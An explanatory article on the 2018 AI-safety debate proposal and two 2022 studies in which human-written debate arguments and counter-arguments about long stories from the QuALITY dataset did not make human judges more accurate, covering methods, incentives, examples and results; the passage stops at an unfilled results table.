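# Single-turn and two-turn debate on hard reading comprehension: the negative results of 2022

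## The debate proposal and the reading test used to try it

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two parties argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check. In 2022, a group at New York University and Stony Brook University tried a written form of it with human debaters and judges, using multiple-choice questions about long stories. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each judge one short argument for each of two answers. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Neither version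 made the judges more accurate. The judges could open the story while they decided, for 90 seconds in the first experiment and within a limit of five minutes per judgment in the second, which was enough time to search the story but not to read it properly.

### Answers that a person cannot check

A question-answering system can give a false answer and an explanation that both sound reasonable. People who could work out the answer themselves would notice the error, but they have little need for the system. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can label a photograph, and a system can learn by copying the labels. A person may be unable to steer a robot through a backflip but can judge the result, so a system can learn from the person's ratings. On harder tasks, the supervisor cannot even judge the result,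 because its flaw is too subtle to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong and would then need to be criticised in turn.

Debate continues that regress until it reaches something a person can judge. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and his co-authors proposed training the agents by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system improves by competing against itself.

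The debate proposal uses a choice of holiday as an example. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the exchange early could have felt sure and been wrong. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, leaving out most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches and the time of year. If both sides argue as well as possible, that one line is evidence about all the lines they did not follow. Similarly, the final score of a game between two Go masters is evidence about an opening move that a novice could not have evaluated.

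Debate has a formal counterpart in complexity theory, where the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one helper supplies a statement x, the answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x), and H can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If an opponent replies with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the first debater needs a statement that H accepts whatever the opponent replies. If the number of alternating statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

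For example, in a debate over how many primes lie below a very large number, Alice states the total and her count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. All of debate's power beyond NP comes from such replies, and the theorem assumes perfect play on both sides. Irving and colleagues call the theorem only an analogy. The original framework also assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

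With human judges, the proposal depends on the unproven claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This holds only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a false case and the judge can recognise the flaw once someone points it out. Irving and his co-authors treat the claim as empirical and allow that it may be true in some settings and false in others. They worried that people would weigh arguments by their prior beliefs, and that a judge might fail to follow a technical dispute even after the debaters had broken it into its smallest steps.

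### Knowing more in place of thinking better

In 2018 no language system could argue at a human level, so nobody could test the claim on debaters more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information the judge cannot see, so that their extra knowledge would stand in for greater ability. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. Given six pixels chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one committed to their labels and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. For human players, the team built a website where two debaters discuss a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and they proposed a similar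 game with an unseen Wikipedia page.

Unlike the original game, these experiments require one side to defend a falsehood, because they test whether the honest debater wins. In the proposal, both agents pick their own answers, possibly the same one, and neither has to lie. If honest debaters beat every liar, a system trained to win should become honest. The experiments keep one safeguard from the proposal, in which a debater can choose a misleading pixel but cannot forge one. Irving and his co-authors hold that debate works only if the revealed material cannot itself be a lie.

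The expertise gap is the difference between what the debaters know and what the judge can find out alone. A long story is an easy way to create one. In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues named two kinds of question that people cannot readily settle: questions about dense technical text, which require expert knowledge, and questions about long texts, which anyone could answer with enough time. They took the long texts as their case study, so a freelance writer who had read a story counted as an expert on it. The right answers were on record, so the experimenters could score the judge, which they could not do with the questions for which people will really need such help. The writers could also attach verbatim excerpts from the story, called snippets, which correspond to the revealed pixels.

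A story is a looser stand-in than a hidden image. Any adult reader can follow the relevant paragraph once it is on the screen, so the judge lacks only time, and in 2022 the judge could search for that paragraph. Later experiments did not allow this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) contrasts its own design, which hides the story from the judge entirely, with the short time limit used in 2022. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the term "information-asymmetric" for debates in which the debaters read the text and the judge sees only the transcript. The information gap in the 2022 experiments was narrower, and its size depended on how much a person can learn from a long story in a minute or two. The data set that supplied the questions includes a measurement of something very close to this.

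### How QuALITY was built

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) designed *QuALITY* to contain questions that nobody could answer from a summary or a well-chosen excerpt. Of its 381 English texts, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are articles from the magazine *Slate* and other nonfiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). The team hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions about it with four answer options per question.

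A pool of 45 crowdworkers then checked the questions in two ways. In the untimed check, three to five workers read the full text, answered each question and marked whether it had a single best answer. The majority vote of these workers and the question's writer determined the correct answer. The team dropped any question that had no clear majority or that most of the workers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

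In the timed check, five other workers read the question and the options with no time limit, then pressed a button to reveal the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Writers earned a bonus for each question that most of the timed workers missed and the untimed readers got right, which encouraged them to write questions that were hard to answer by searching. The hard subset consists of the 3,360 questions, almost exactly half, that a majority of the timed workers got wrong.

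"Hard" here means hard for a person in a hurry. On a sample of 367 questions, the team asked three new readers per question, with no time limit, and took their majority vote. The vote was correct on 93.5% of all the questions, 97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones. The timed workers had averaged 48.2% over all questions, where blind guessing among four options gives 25%. Even 45 seconds with the text therefore helps, but reading the whole story helps much more, which leaves a gap for a debater to fill. The timed workers also improved, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably by finding better ways to search.

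Hard questions don't always depend on the whole plot, either. Untimed readers judged that 26.1% of the hard questions needed at least a third of the text as context, compared with 21.7% of the easy ones. For most hard questions, a smaller part of the story is enough if the reader can find it and see that it matters, so a well-chosen snippet could help.

The best model that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 55.4%. This helps to explain why humans wrote the 2022 arguments, because a system that gets nearly half of the questions wrong makes a poor expert. On the leaderboard of NYU MLL's *QuALITY* page, last updated in September 2024, the top system is built around OpenAI's GPT-4o and scores 83.1%, with 77.3% on the hard subset. The leaderboard has no entries for the stronger models of the two years since, so current systems probably score higher. *PEEK* (2026), a paper on AI agents that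 work with very long inputs, rejects the data set as a test for such agents because the stories fit into a single model call and even small models exceed 70%. These model scores do not affect the experiments with human judges, which depend on how fast people read.

### Chance level and baselines

The 2022 experiments cut the four options to two, the correct answer and one incorrect option, called the distractor. Parrish and colleagues kept an incorrect option if at least three of the five timed workers had chosen it, or if more than half of the full readers had named it the best distractor. Unlike the hard subset, their selection could therefore include questions that most timed workers had answered correctly.

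Guessing between two options gives 50%, but a judge who scores 65% after reading the debaters' arguments may have got nothing from them. If each worker in the timed check either found the answer or guessed blindly, a score of 48.2% on four options means that about 31% found it (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.25 ≈ 0.48). With two options, the same workers would score about 65% without any arguments (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5 ≈ 0.65). This estimate is rough, since the judges of 2022 had twice as long and faced distractors picked for their appeal. Still, judges in the single-turn study who had only the passage scored between 62.5% and 70.2%, depending on how the distractor had qualified.

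Any claim that debate helps therefore depends on a baseline, which is the accuracy of similar judges on similar questions with one ingredient taken away. The choice of baseline can change the size of an effect and even its direction. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological topic before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain of about 16 percentage points over the participants' initial accuracy but less than 8 over chance. Carro and her co-authors recorded prior beliefs because a score taken only after the debate cannot separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already thought.

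Debate has one advantage over research on ordinary explanations. Parrish and her co-authors note that in many studies where a model's explanations helped people, the model was better at the task than the people were. Those people could have gained just by deferring to the model. In a debate, each answer has its own advocate, so deferring does not help the judge choose an answer.

It is harder to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the evidence in it. The digit experiment of 2018 compared pixels chosen by debaters with pixels chosen at random, so its gain of almost 30 points combines the effect of a contest with the effect of having anyone pick out informative pixels. The same problem arises with stories. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens once the judge can see the passage,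 and infer that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of claims. Later experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge consults a single expert who has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

The single-turn study used three conditions: the passage alone (P), the passage with snippets (PS), and the passage with snippets and arguments (PSA). Comparing P with PS shows the value of the snippets, and comparing PS with PSA shows what the arguments add to them. The two-turn study kept only PS and PSA. Its stated goal was for judges to do better than they would have done on their own, but judges in PS already have some help because they see snippets from both sides. It is therefore harder for arguments to show an improvement over PS than over P.

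## The single-turn experiment: one argument for each answer

Bowman's group at New York University ran the single-turn study as an early step towards sandwiching experiments, as he explains in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022). In such an experiment, people who lack some expertise try to reach expert-level answers with an assistant's help, and experts then check how well they did. The group planned to use reading time in place of expertise. Bowman estimated that a text of about 5,000 words takes 20 minutes to read, and he wanted to know whether people could reliably answer hard questions about it if nobody involved spent those 20 minutes.

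The study relaxed that last condition, since the human writers read the stories. Bowman expected their arguments to be a better test of whether the approach was promising than a language model's would be. If judges gain nothing from competent human writers' arguments, they are unlikely to gain from a weak model's.

### Which wrong answer to defend

Parrish and colleagues took their questions from a draft version of QuALITY and needed one incorrect option per question that a writer could plausibly defend. Using the votes that Pang and colleagues had collected, they accepted an option if most of the timed workers had picked it or most of the full readers had named it the best distractor. About half of the chosen distractors met both criteria. The team discarded any question where no incorrect option met either criterion.

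People in a hurry and people who know the story can find different mistakes tempting. The copy of QuALITY on Hugging Face, a website that hosts data sets and models, includes the individual votes on a question about a space pilot whose retirement alarms his employers. The correct answer is that training a new pilot is slow and expensive and nobody else will be ready. Three of the five timed workers chose it. The other two chose the option that his retirement might inspire more people to stop working, but two votes are too few to make it a distractor. Two of the three untimed readers picked out a different option, that the world has too few working people to supply a replacement. That option would qualify under the second criterion, although no timed worker chose it.

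### Fourteen writers and their bonuses

The team advertised the writing job on Upwork, a freelancing platform, and received 112 applications. They invited 26 applicants to a paid test, and 24 completed it. In the test, each applicant studied ten example arguments about one passage and then wrote ten of their own about another. Two researchers rated how convincing the arguments were, how useful the snippets were, and how closely a judge would have to read. The team hired the 14 applicants with the best scores.

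A writer read a story and then, for each question, argued for one of the two options. About half of the options each writer defended were correct. An argument could have at most 500 characters, and the writer had to support it with one to three snippets of at most 250 characters each. These limits kept the material short enough to read under time pressure. Writers cited their snippets by number because the team hoped to train a language model on the arguments later and wanted a uniform style.

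The writers learned which answer was correct only when they saw how judges had voted. The votes also determined their bonus. During the writing phase, a separate pool of pilot judges rated the arguments, with five judges per question. For each judge who chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned $0.10 if that answer was correct and $0.50 if it was incorrect. Parrish and colleagues set the higher rate because false answers are harder to defend. If seven in ten judges choose correctly, an argument for the right answer earns $0.35 on average (5 × 0.7 × $0.10) and an argument for the wrong answer earns $0.75 (5 × 0.3 × $0.50).

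Someone who has just read a story will usually know which of two answers is right, even if the researchers don't say. A writer who could tell therefore had five times as much to gain from convincing a judge of the wrong answer as of the right one. Unlike the zero-sum game of the original proposal, this scheme gave the writer arguing for the wrong answer more to gain, which, if it had any effect, made the judge's task harder.

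Writers also had little time for each argument. They received $18 per passage plus an average of $7.43 in bonuses, or about $21 an hour after Upwork's fees, based on the team's estimate that one passage took an hour. If reading took 20 minutes of that hour, as Bowman's estimate suggests, writers had about 40 minutes for some 14 arguments, or a little under three minutes each. Practice may have made up for some of this. Writers completed up to 26 passages and, while writing new arguments, could see how many judges had chosen each of their earlier ones.

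### Ninety seconds with the story

For the main experiment, the team recruited new judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Applicants answered ten questions about five short passages, none longer than 184 words. Of the 400 who tried, 249 scored above 90%, and 194 of those went on to judge. The judges were therefore careful readers of short texts, but the test did not measure how well they could find information in a long one.

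Judges could study the question and the two answer options for as long as they liked. Pressing a button started a 90-second timer and revealed the full story, along with any snippets and arguments included in that condition. Clicking a snippet scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it. Judges could submit an answer at any point, and most did before the timer ran out. After 90 seconds, everything except the question and the options disappeared, and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose. Parrish and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong.

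Three judges answered each question in each condition. Each judge worked in one condition at a time and switched between conditions over three rounds, in an order that the team randomised and balanced across judges. No judge answered the same question twice. After each answer, the judge learned whether it was correct.

Judges received $0.15 per task plus $0.40 for a correct answer. At 65% accuracy and 90 seconds per task, this comes to $16.40 an hour. The team kept the base pay low to discourage guessing, but with only two options, a blind guess earns $0.35 on average, compared with $0.41 for a judge who is right 65% of the time. A guess takes only a few seconds, so guessing would have paid much more per hour.

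The experiment therefore depended on catch trials, which are easy questions that check whether people are paying attention. About a tenth of the tasks were catch trials. In P, the answer was easy to find by skimming or searching for a phrase. In PS and PSA, the team gave the incorrect option snippets or an argument from a different question about the same story, so anyone who looked at them would notice that they did not fit. Workers who had done at least five catch trials in a condition and got fewer than 60% right could not continue. A worker would typically have completed about 50 tasks in the condition before this rule could apply. The rule excluded only 6.2% of workers, and the median worker with at least five catch trials got 88.9% of them right, whereas widespread guessing would have produced a figure much closer to 50%.

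### One question in three versions

Parrish and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about a science-fiction story. In *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963), Seymour "Si" Pond, the world's only trained space pilot, retires after six trips. His employers give him a banquet and an antique gold watch. Si then goes to Manhattan to spend some of his money, and a woman called Natalie recognises him in the Kudos Room, a hotel bar famous for its celebrities.

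The question reads, "What clearly showed a sense [sic] humbleness presented by Si?" The correct option is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity in the Kudos Room. The distractor is his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received the watch.

In P, the judge has these two options and the whole story. The quickest approach is to search for words from the options. A search for "gold watch" leads to the first sentence. A search for "quaint" leads to the same paragraph, but the word there describes the watch, which is quaint because its wearer winds it by moving. The Kudos Room comes later. Si looks around the bar for famous people and is disappointed to see none, which suggests that he does not think of himself as famous. To notice this, the judge has to reach the right page and read it with some care.

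In PS, the judge also sees three snippets for each option, without an explanation of why they matter. The snippets for the correct option show Si enjoying a drink of the kind he used to dream about in his spacecraft, replying awkwardly when Natalie notices the space pin on his lapel, and marvelling at her beauty. The snippets for the distractor all come from the first few paragraphs and show that Si does not share his employers' standards, would sooner retire on a limited income than fly again, and would have liked a more tangible reward than a watch.

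PSA adds the reasoning. One writer claims that Si looks up to the Kudos Room, feels humbled to be there and plays down his achievements when Natalie recognises him. The other claims that Si has no interest in status symbols or a higher standard of living and wants only enough money for necessities. The second argument sounds like a good description of a humble man, but it does not address how Si behaved at the banquet, which is what the option is about.

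The third snippet for the distractor also leaves out something important. The excerpt that Parrish and colleagues print ends with Si wishing for something more tangible "in the way of reward". In Reynolds's story the sentence continues, and the reward he has in mind is a few more shares for his portfolio, which fits poorly with a man who wants only the necessities. The complete sentence has about 225 characters, so it would have fit within the limit. Like the debaters in the digit experiment of 2018, a writer of snippets could mislead the judge but could not forge evidence. The writer could also choose where a quotation stopped. A judge who clicked on this snippet would have seen the rest of the sentence beside the highlighted words.

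In the argument for the correct answer, the writer claims that Si downplays his accomplishments, but the snippet cited for this only shows him confirming that he is wearing a space pin. An exchange slightly later in the story supports the claim much better, but it is in neither the argument nor the snippets. In the copy of the story on Hugging Face, Natalie admires his six runs to the planets, and Si replies "modestly" that two of them went only to the Moon.

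The six snippets total about 200 words and the two arguments about 165. Bowman estimates that reading 5,000 words takes 20 minutes, or 250 words per minute. At that speed, a judge in PS needs about 47 seconds to read the snippets, and a judge in PSA needs about 87 seconds to read the snippets and both arguments. For this question, a PSA judge who read them all had almost no time left to check them against the story.

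One commenter on Bowman's post asked whether a question must be bad if there are high-quality arguments for several of its answers. Bowman replied that in most cases one of the arguments is quite misleading, and that readers under the time limit could not reliably tell which. Without the time limit or any arguments, people get about 90% of the questions right. The question about Si is vaguer than most people would like, but one example doesn't show how many of the others were similarly vague.

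### Accuracy with and without the arguments

Judges were most accurate in PS and least accurate in P, with PSA in between. Parrish and colleagues show this in a chart of the proportion of questions that none, one, two or all three judges answered correctly. The order is the same whether one counts questions that all three got right or those that at least two got right. In the text, they do not give an overall percentage for each condition or report a significance test for this comparison. The only percentages are in an appendix, which divides the questions by how the distractor qualified.

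| Who had favoured the distractor | P (passage only) | PS (with snippets) | PSA (with snippets and arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both timed workers and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed workers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In each row, adding the snippets to the passage raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 percentage points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points. About half of the distractors had met both criteria, so the overall figures must be close to 65–69% for P, 73% for PS and 70–71% for PSA, regardless of how the other half was divided. These figures show no benefit from the arguments, but whether a drop of two or three points is more than chance depends on how precise the estimates are.

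Judges in PSA scored between 1.0 and 5.2 points higher than judges who had only the passage, but the comparison with PS suggests that the snippets were responsible. Without the PS condition, researchers could have credited the arguments and taken the result as a modest success for debate. No judge saw arguments without snippets, so the study cannot show whether an argument alone would have helped.

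Even the snippets closed only about a quarter of the gap between judges' accuracy with the passage alone and the roughly 90% that untimed readers reach. Judges in PS could go straight to the parts of the story each writer considered most important, but still chose the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.

The table shows that judges in condition P found questions easiest when the distractor had fooled the timed workers, and hardest when only full readers had favoured it. This surprised Parrish and colleagues, who had expected the timed workers' distractors to cause the most trouble because P closely resembles the timed check in QuALITY. They noted that the judges of 2022 had more time and fewer options to search for, but admitted that this does not explain why the order was reversed. They ruled out the explanation that writers could make a better case for the distractors that full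 readers favoured, because the difference should then have been largest in PSA. It was 7.7 points in P, 1.7 in PS and 3.5 in PSA.

The question about Si suggests another possible reason, though nobody has tested it. Someone who knows the story may pick a distractor because it mentions something that happens there, such as the banquet. A hurried judge who searches for that event will find it and may take this as confirmation. Snippets for the correct answer would then be especially useful, because they direct the judge to a part of the story that the search missed. This would fit the gain of almost ten points from snippets on these questions.

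Differences between judges are unlikely to explain the overall result. Accuracy varied widely between workers, and those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. Judges also improved by about four points between their first ten tasks in a condition and their last ten. This is as large as some of the effects in the table, so it could have distorted the comparison if everyone had done the conditions in the same order. But the order was balanced, and judges improved by about the same amount in all three conditions.

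### The released arguments and the limits of the result

Parrish and colleagues released the arguments, the snippets and the judges' answers. The data set contains 2,944 arguments about 112 passages, in 1,472 pairs that each include one argument for the correct answer. Each argument has 2.4 snippets on average. The team left out passages from the part of QuALITY whose answers are not public, because the arguments would have revealed those answers. They had also removed questions that later proved ambiguous, according to the QuALITY records.

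The data set was useful whatever the experiment found, because it was built to help train models that argue for a possible answer and cite evidence for it. Most systems that give explanations defend only the answer they chose, but Parrish and colleagues note that users also want to know why the other answers are wrong. Half of the data set consists of arguments for wrong answers, with a record of how many people believed each one. Later in 2022, the same group used the arguments in the data set as the first round of its two-turn study.

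Despite their paper's blunt title, Parrish and colleagues write that the negative result may be specific to their set-up and "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. They concede that the time limit made the task artificial, although somewhat shorter and longer limits made little difference in pilot tests. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. The researchers wonder whether a method that deliberately shows people false claims is misguided, but point out that AI systems already produce false claims, usually without an opponent to warn the user.

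Bowman was similarly restrained. He said the paper reported the work earlier than he normally would have, and he called the result "a very slight update" towards the view that debate is difficult to use in practice. He did not expect it to change anyone's opinion of debate unless they cared about this particular, very constrained version. This seems fair, because the experiment found only that people with 90 seconds, a searchable story and relevant quotations did no better when they were also given two short essays. It included no rebuttal, which the original proposal relies on.

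The two writers in each pair worked independently and did not reply to each other, so nobody told the judge that the writer arguing for the banquet had written nothing about it, or that the quotation about the watch stopped too early. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need such replies to work. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, agreed in a comment on Bowman's post. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated, and said that if they could not, it would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning. Bowman's group had already chosen rebuttals as its next step.

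## The two-turn experiment: adding counter-arguments

For their second study, Parrish and colleagues reused the stories, questions, arguments and snippets from the first and hired new writers to write counter-arguments. Judges answered each question twice, first with only the original arguments, then with the counter-arguments added. If the single-turn debates had failed because nobody pointed out the errors in the misleading argument, the second answers should have been better. The researchers also wanted a quick indication of whether longer debates about these questions would be worthwhile.

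Besides adding counter-arguments, the second study gave judges up to five minutes for each answer, where Parrish and colleagues had previously allowed 90 seconds. It also let judges abstain and used a smaller, more carefully chosen group. These changes make it risky to compare accuracy across the two studies, so the evidence about counter-arguments comes from comparisons within the second one.

### Writers who answer an existing argument

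The new writers came from Upwork, like the first group. Of the 32 people who applied, 14 completed a paid test in which they wrote 15 counter-arguments about one story. Two graders gave each counter-argument three scores from 1 to 5, for how convincing it was, how useful its snippets were and how directly it addressed the argument it attacked. For full marks on directness, a writer had to name a relevant weakness and give evidence of it. The paper gives the number of writers hired as ten in the main text but twelve in the appendix.

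Each writer received sets of six stories with 10 to 14 questions per story. For every question, the writer saw both original arguments with their snippets and attacked one of them. Writers argued against option A for the first half of a story's questions and option B for the rest, so that they could keep track of their side. Adding their own snippets was optional. Parrish and colleagues told them to respond to the argument in front of them instead of making a new case for the other answer, and in a later check of four stories, most of them had done so.

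A finished exchange consisted of two arguments and two counter-arguments. Counter-argument writers saw the opening arguments but not each other's counter-arguments, and the original writers had no chance to reply. The second turn therefore let writers object to false claims in the opening arguments, but left no way to answer false claims in the counter-arguments.

Writers still earned larger bonuses for defending an incorrect answer, which was the harder job. Three judges from a pilot study rated each exchange. A writer earned $0.20 for each judge who chose the correct answer the writer was defending, and $0.75 for each judge who chose an incorrect one. An abstention also counted as a success for the incorrect side. The two sides would earn the same on average if 79% of judges answered correctly (0.20 × 0.79 ≈ 0.75 × 0.21). Only the final answers the judges gave after looking at the story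 counted, so a writer gained nothing from a claim that fooled a judge at first but that the judge rejected after checking it.

### Choosing the judges and the time limit

The team also recruited the judges through Upwork, because they wanted people who would finish a whole batch of tasks. The 144 applicants each had to write two short paragraphs, one on whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and the other telling a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The team rated 56 applicants as strong candidates and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

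All 32 judges took part in the pilot and answered each question three times. They gave their first answer after reading the opening arguments and snippets, or the snippets alone, and their second after reading the counter-arguments. They had no time limit for these two answers but could not see the story. They could then open the story for up to five minutes before giving a third answer. The 16 judges who did best on the third answer went on to the main experiment.

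Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to set the time limit. The 16 selected judges took a median of 73 seconds on the first answer, 56 on the second and 117 on the third. A quarter of the first answers took longer than 101 seconds, and a quarter of the third took longer than 195. These add up to 296 seconds, so the team allowed five minutes per answer. They published the pilot's response times but not its accuracy, which is a pity because the pilot was the only part of either study in which judges had to decide without the story.

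In the main experiment, the judge could consult the story for both answers, and the screen worked much as it had in the first study. After the first answer, the judge received the second round of material and had up to five more minutes. At 250 words per minute, a judge could read about 2,500 words in the ten minutes in total, or half of a typical story, but the arguments and snippets would take some of that time.

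Judges answered on a seven-position slider. It started in the middle, which meant abstaining, and had three positions on each side for slight, moderate and full confidence in that answer. Parrish and colleagues included abstention because in high-stakes settings giving no answer can be better than giving a wrong one. A judge who abstains at the right times is well calibrated, meaning that the judge's confidence matches how often the answers are correct. After the second answer to each question, judges learned how much they had earned on it, so they could adjust.

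The team kept only PS and PSA, reasoning that the first study had already shown that snippets help. But the judges in that study had 90 seconds. Nobody knows how the 16 selected judges would have done without snippets, given five minutes and a search function.

The PS judges also answered twice, presumably seeing any new snippets from the counter-arguments before their second answer. They are a useful control because people may improve on a second attempt from having more time with the story and more quotations to consult. If the counter-arguments themselves helped, the PSA judges should have improved more than the PS judges.

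### The alien ship and the bounty hunters

The paper includes one complete exchange, about a question that the team picked at random. The question is about *The Snare* (Smith, 1956), a science-fiction story in which five people from a settlement on the Moon come across a huge metal object. Four of them climb inside, and the door shuts behind them. The object is a spaceship run by a talking machine, and it has begun a six-month journey to the planet of the aliens who built it. Kane, a pilot, gets drunk and beats his fist against a wall. The machine begs him to stop, because its masters will be displeased if he arrives damaged. It later gives in when Kane starts to strangle the narrator and threatens to kill everyone on board unless the ship turns back.

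The question asks what the alien ship's main concern is. In the correct option, the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master. The distractor differs only in the recipients, who are bounty hunters pursuing the passengers.

The writer defending the correct answer cites the machine's plea, its admission that it will have failed if the passengers arrive dead, and its surrender. The writer adds, correctly, that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge could confirm this by searching for "bounty", and so could a judge in PS, since the word is in the answer option.

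The writer defending the distractor points out that the machine has more than one master, perhaps because the correct option uses the singular. The writer then quotes Kane asking what the machine's remark about damaged passengers indicates, and claims that Kane is hinting at bounty hunters. In Smith's story, Kane goes on to explain that he thinks the machine has a conscience, so he can coerce it by threatening the passengers. Like the quotation about the gold watch in the first study, this one stops just before the words that would have undermined the argument.

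In the second round, another writer attacks the argument for the correct answer as deceptive, claiming that it hides the ill intent of the ship's masters, who are "likely bounty hunters from context clues" and built the ship to capture these particular people. The writer cites two snippets as support. In one, Kane grunts, "The end of the line," which sounds ominous, but in the story he has only reached a blank wall at the end of a corridor. In the other, he compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare. The ship is a trap, but Kane explains in the same speech that the aliens left it on the Moon thousands of years ago, when humans lived in caves, so they could not have been hunting anyone now on board.

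In the counter-argument on the other side, the writer repeats that the story contains no bounty hunters and adds that nobody refers to the passengers as captives. The word "captive" never appears, but Kane does complain that they will be prisoners when they arrive. More usefully, the writer explains what the masters want with the passengers, quoting the machine's assurance that they "merely wish to question and examine you". This is better evidence about the masters than anything in the opening arguments, because the machine is replying to a passenger who has just asked what the masters intend to do.

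For this question, the second round added a decisive quotation and a new false accusation that nobody could answer. If the judges in PS received the new snippets, they saw the quotation but not the accusation. The question seems easier than most of its kind, because a single search nearly settles it.

### Paying judges to admit doubt

The bonus for each answer depended on its correctness and the judge's confidence. Parrish and colleagues began with a scheme they called "simple". Judges were more confident in the first two rounds than the team had expected, so the team switched to a scheme that encouraged abstention, called the strict scheme here.

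| Judge's response | Simple scheme | Strict scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, full confidence | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Correct, moderate confidence | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Correct, slight confidence | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstention | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Incorrect, slight confidence | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Incorrect, moderate confidence | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Incorrect, full confidence | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

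Suppose a judge has a probability p of being right. Under the simple scheme, moving the slider one position away from the middle earns 0.30p − 0.05(1 − p) dollars on average, while abstaining always earns 0.15. The two amounts are equal when 0.35p = 0.20, so a judge who is more than about 57% sure should move the slider.

The same reasoning applies to each further step. If a step adds g to the bonus when the answer is correct and subtracts l when it is incorrect, taking the step raises the expected bonus whenever p is greater than l / (g + l).

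| Step | Simple scheme: g, l and break-even point | Strict scheme: g, l and break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| From abstention to slight confidence | $0.15, $0.20: 57.1% | $0.15, $0.37: 71.2% |
| From slight to moderate confidence | $0.15, $0.25: 62.5% | $0.05, $0.16: 76.2% |
| From moderate to full confidence | $0.15, $0.30: 66.7% | $0.05, $0.22: 81.5% |

Parrish and colleagues give somewhat higher thresholds. They write that under the simple scheme, abstaining earns the most below 60% accuracy and full confidence earns the most from 70%. For the strict scheme, they give 75% and 85%. The difference comes from rounding. They calculated a judge's earnings from 200 answers at accuracy levels five percentage points apart, then took the first level at which each strategy earned the most. At 55% accuracy under the simple scheme, for example, always abstaining earns $30 and always choosing slight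 confidence earns $28.50. At 60%, slight confidence earns $32, so the break-even point lies between these two levels. It is 57.1% when calculated from the bonus table.

This rounding makes little practical difference, but the bonuses help explain why judges seldom abstained at first. Under the simple scheme, a judge who has no idea of the answer and guesses with slight confidence earns 12.5 cents on average, compared with 15 cents for abstaining. A judge who dislikes seeming indecisive, as several said they did, gives up only 2.5 cents by guessing. Under the strict scheme, the same guess earns 9 cents on average and abstaining earns 20, so guessing costs the judge 11 cents.

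Besides changing the bonuses, the team sent the judges a note saying that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task and that it was far better to abstain than to be wrong. They also assured the judges that abstaining often would not get them removed from the study. The judges had also had more practice by this time. Any difference between the two schemes could therefore come from the money, the note, the practice or a combination of them.

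### Accuracy before and after the counter-arguments

The table below gives the percentages of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. Parrish and colleagues also report the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The last column converts that ratio to an accuracy rate, which is the percentage of answers that were correct when abstentions are excluded.

| Scheme, answer and condition | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct-to-incorrect ratio | Accuracy without abstentions |
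|---|---|---|---|---|---|
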